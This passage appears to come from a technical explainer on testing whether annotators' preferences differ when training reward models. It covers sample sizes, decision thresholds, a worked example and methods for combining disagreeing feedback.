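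Measuring the variation on each question separately also requires much more data than testing for it across all questions. Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule that classifies the disagreement on each question, and a formula for how many answers guarantee a 95% probability of classifying one question correctly. If the variance is at least 0.025 from its threshold and the share of people with no clear preference is at least 10 percentage points from its threshold, the formula requires about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 pairs of repeated answers, and 960 answers from people who are allowed to abstain. These bounds are conservative. The paper's simulations used 512 single answers per question and at most 64 of each other kind, with somewhat larger margins from the thresholds.

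### What to do with the result

Before running the test, the analyst should decide how much variation would matter. One possible threshold is a standard deviation of 0.5 in a weight. If the average person is indifferent between two answers, someone one standard deviation above the average would then choose the favoured answer 62% of the time. After the test, the analyst can compare this threshold with the estimated standard deviation and its one-sided 95% upper limit.

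| Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|
| The data have no annotator identifiers | Collect comparisons that record who made them. A good fit to anonymous data does not show that people agree. |
| The upper limit is below the threshold | Keep the single reward model, even if the test rejects. |
| The upper limit is above the threshold, and either the test does not reject or the estimate is below the threshold | Ask the annotators more questions and repeat the test. |
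| The test rejects and the estimate is above the threshold, but the evidence disappears after checks for other causes | Correct the reward model or the survey design and repeat the test. |
| The test rejects, the estimate is above the threshold, and the evidence remains after those checks | Fit a mixture or personalised model. |

In the numerical case, the estimated standard deviation is 0.42. The upper limit for the variance is 0.18 + 1.645 × 0.09 = 0.32, so the upper limit for the standard deviation is 0.57. The test rejects the single-reward model, but the data do not show whether the standard deviation exceeds 0.5, so the analyst should collect more comparisons before fitting a mixture. The limit is approximate because the standard error is calculated on the assumption that the variation is small.

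A decision to keep the single reward model applies only to the directions tested. Annotators who agree about length may still disagree about politeness.

Letting annotators say that they have no preference also helps. If many do so, Saravanan and colleagues recommend asking for more information before deciding whether to personalise. Otherwise the developer may fit separate models to people who were guessing.

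An analyst who fits a mixture should compare its predictions with those of the single reward model on new choices by the same annotators. A better fit to the original data is not enough, because a mixture has more parameters. If the mixture does not predict better, the developer has little reason to use it.

Some developers will still need one reward function for everyone, for example because they know nothing about a new user. Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* proposes another way to combine feedback from people who disagree, on the grounds that the standard method gives too much influence to weak preferences and too little to strong ones. Shirali and colleagues note that choosing between these methods is partly a policy decision, since a developer may want to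 give disadvantaged groups more weight than a simple average would.
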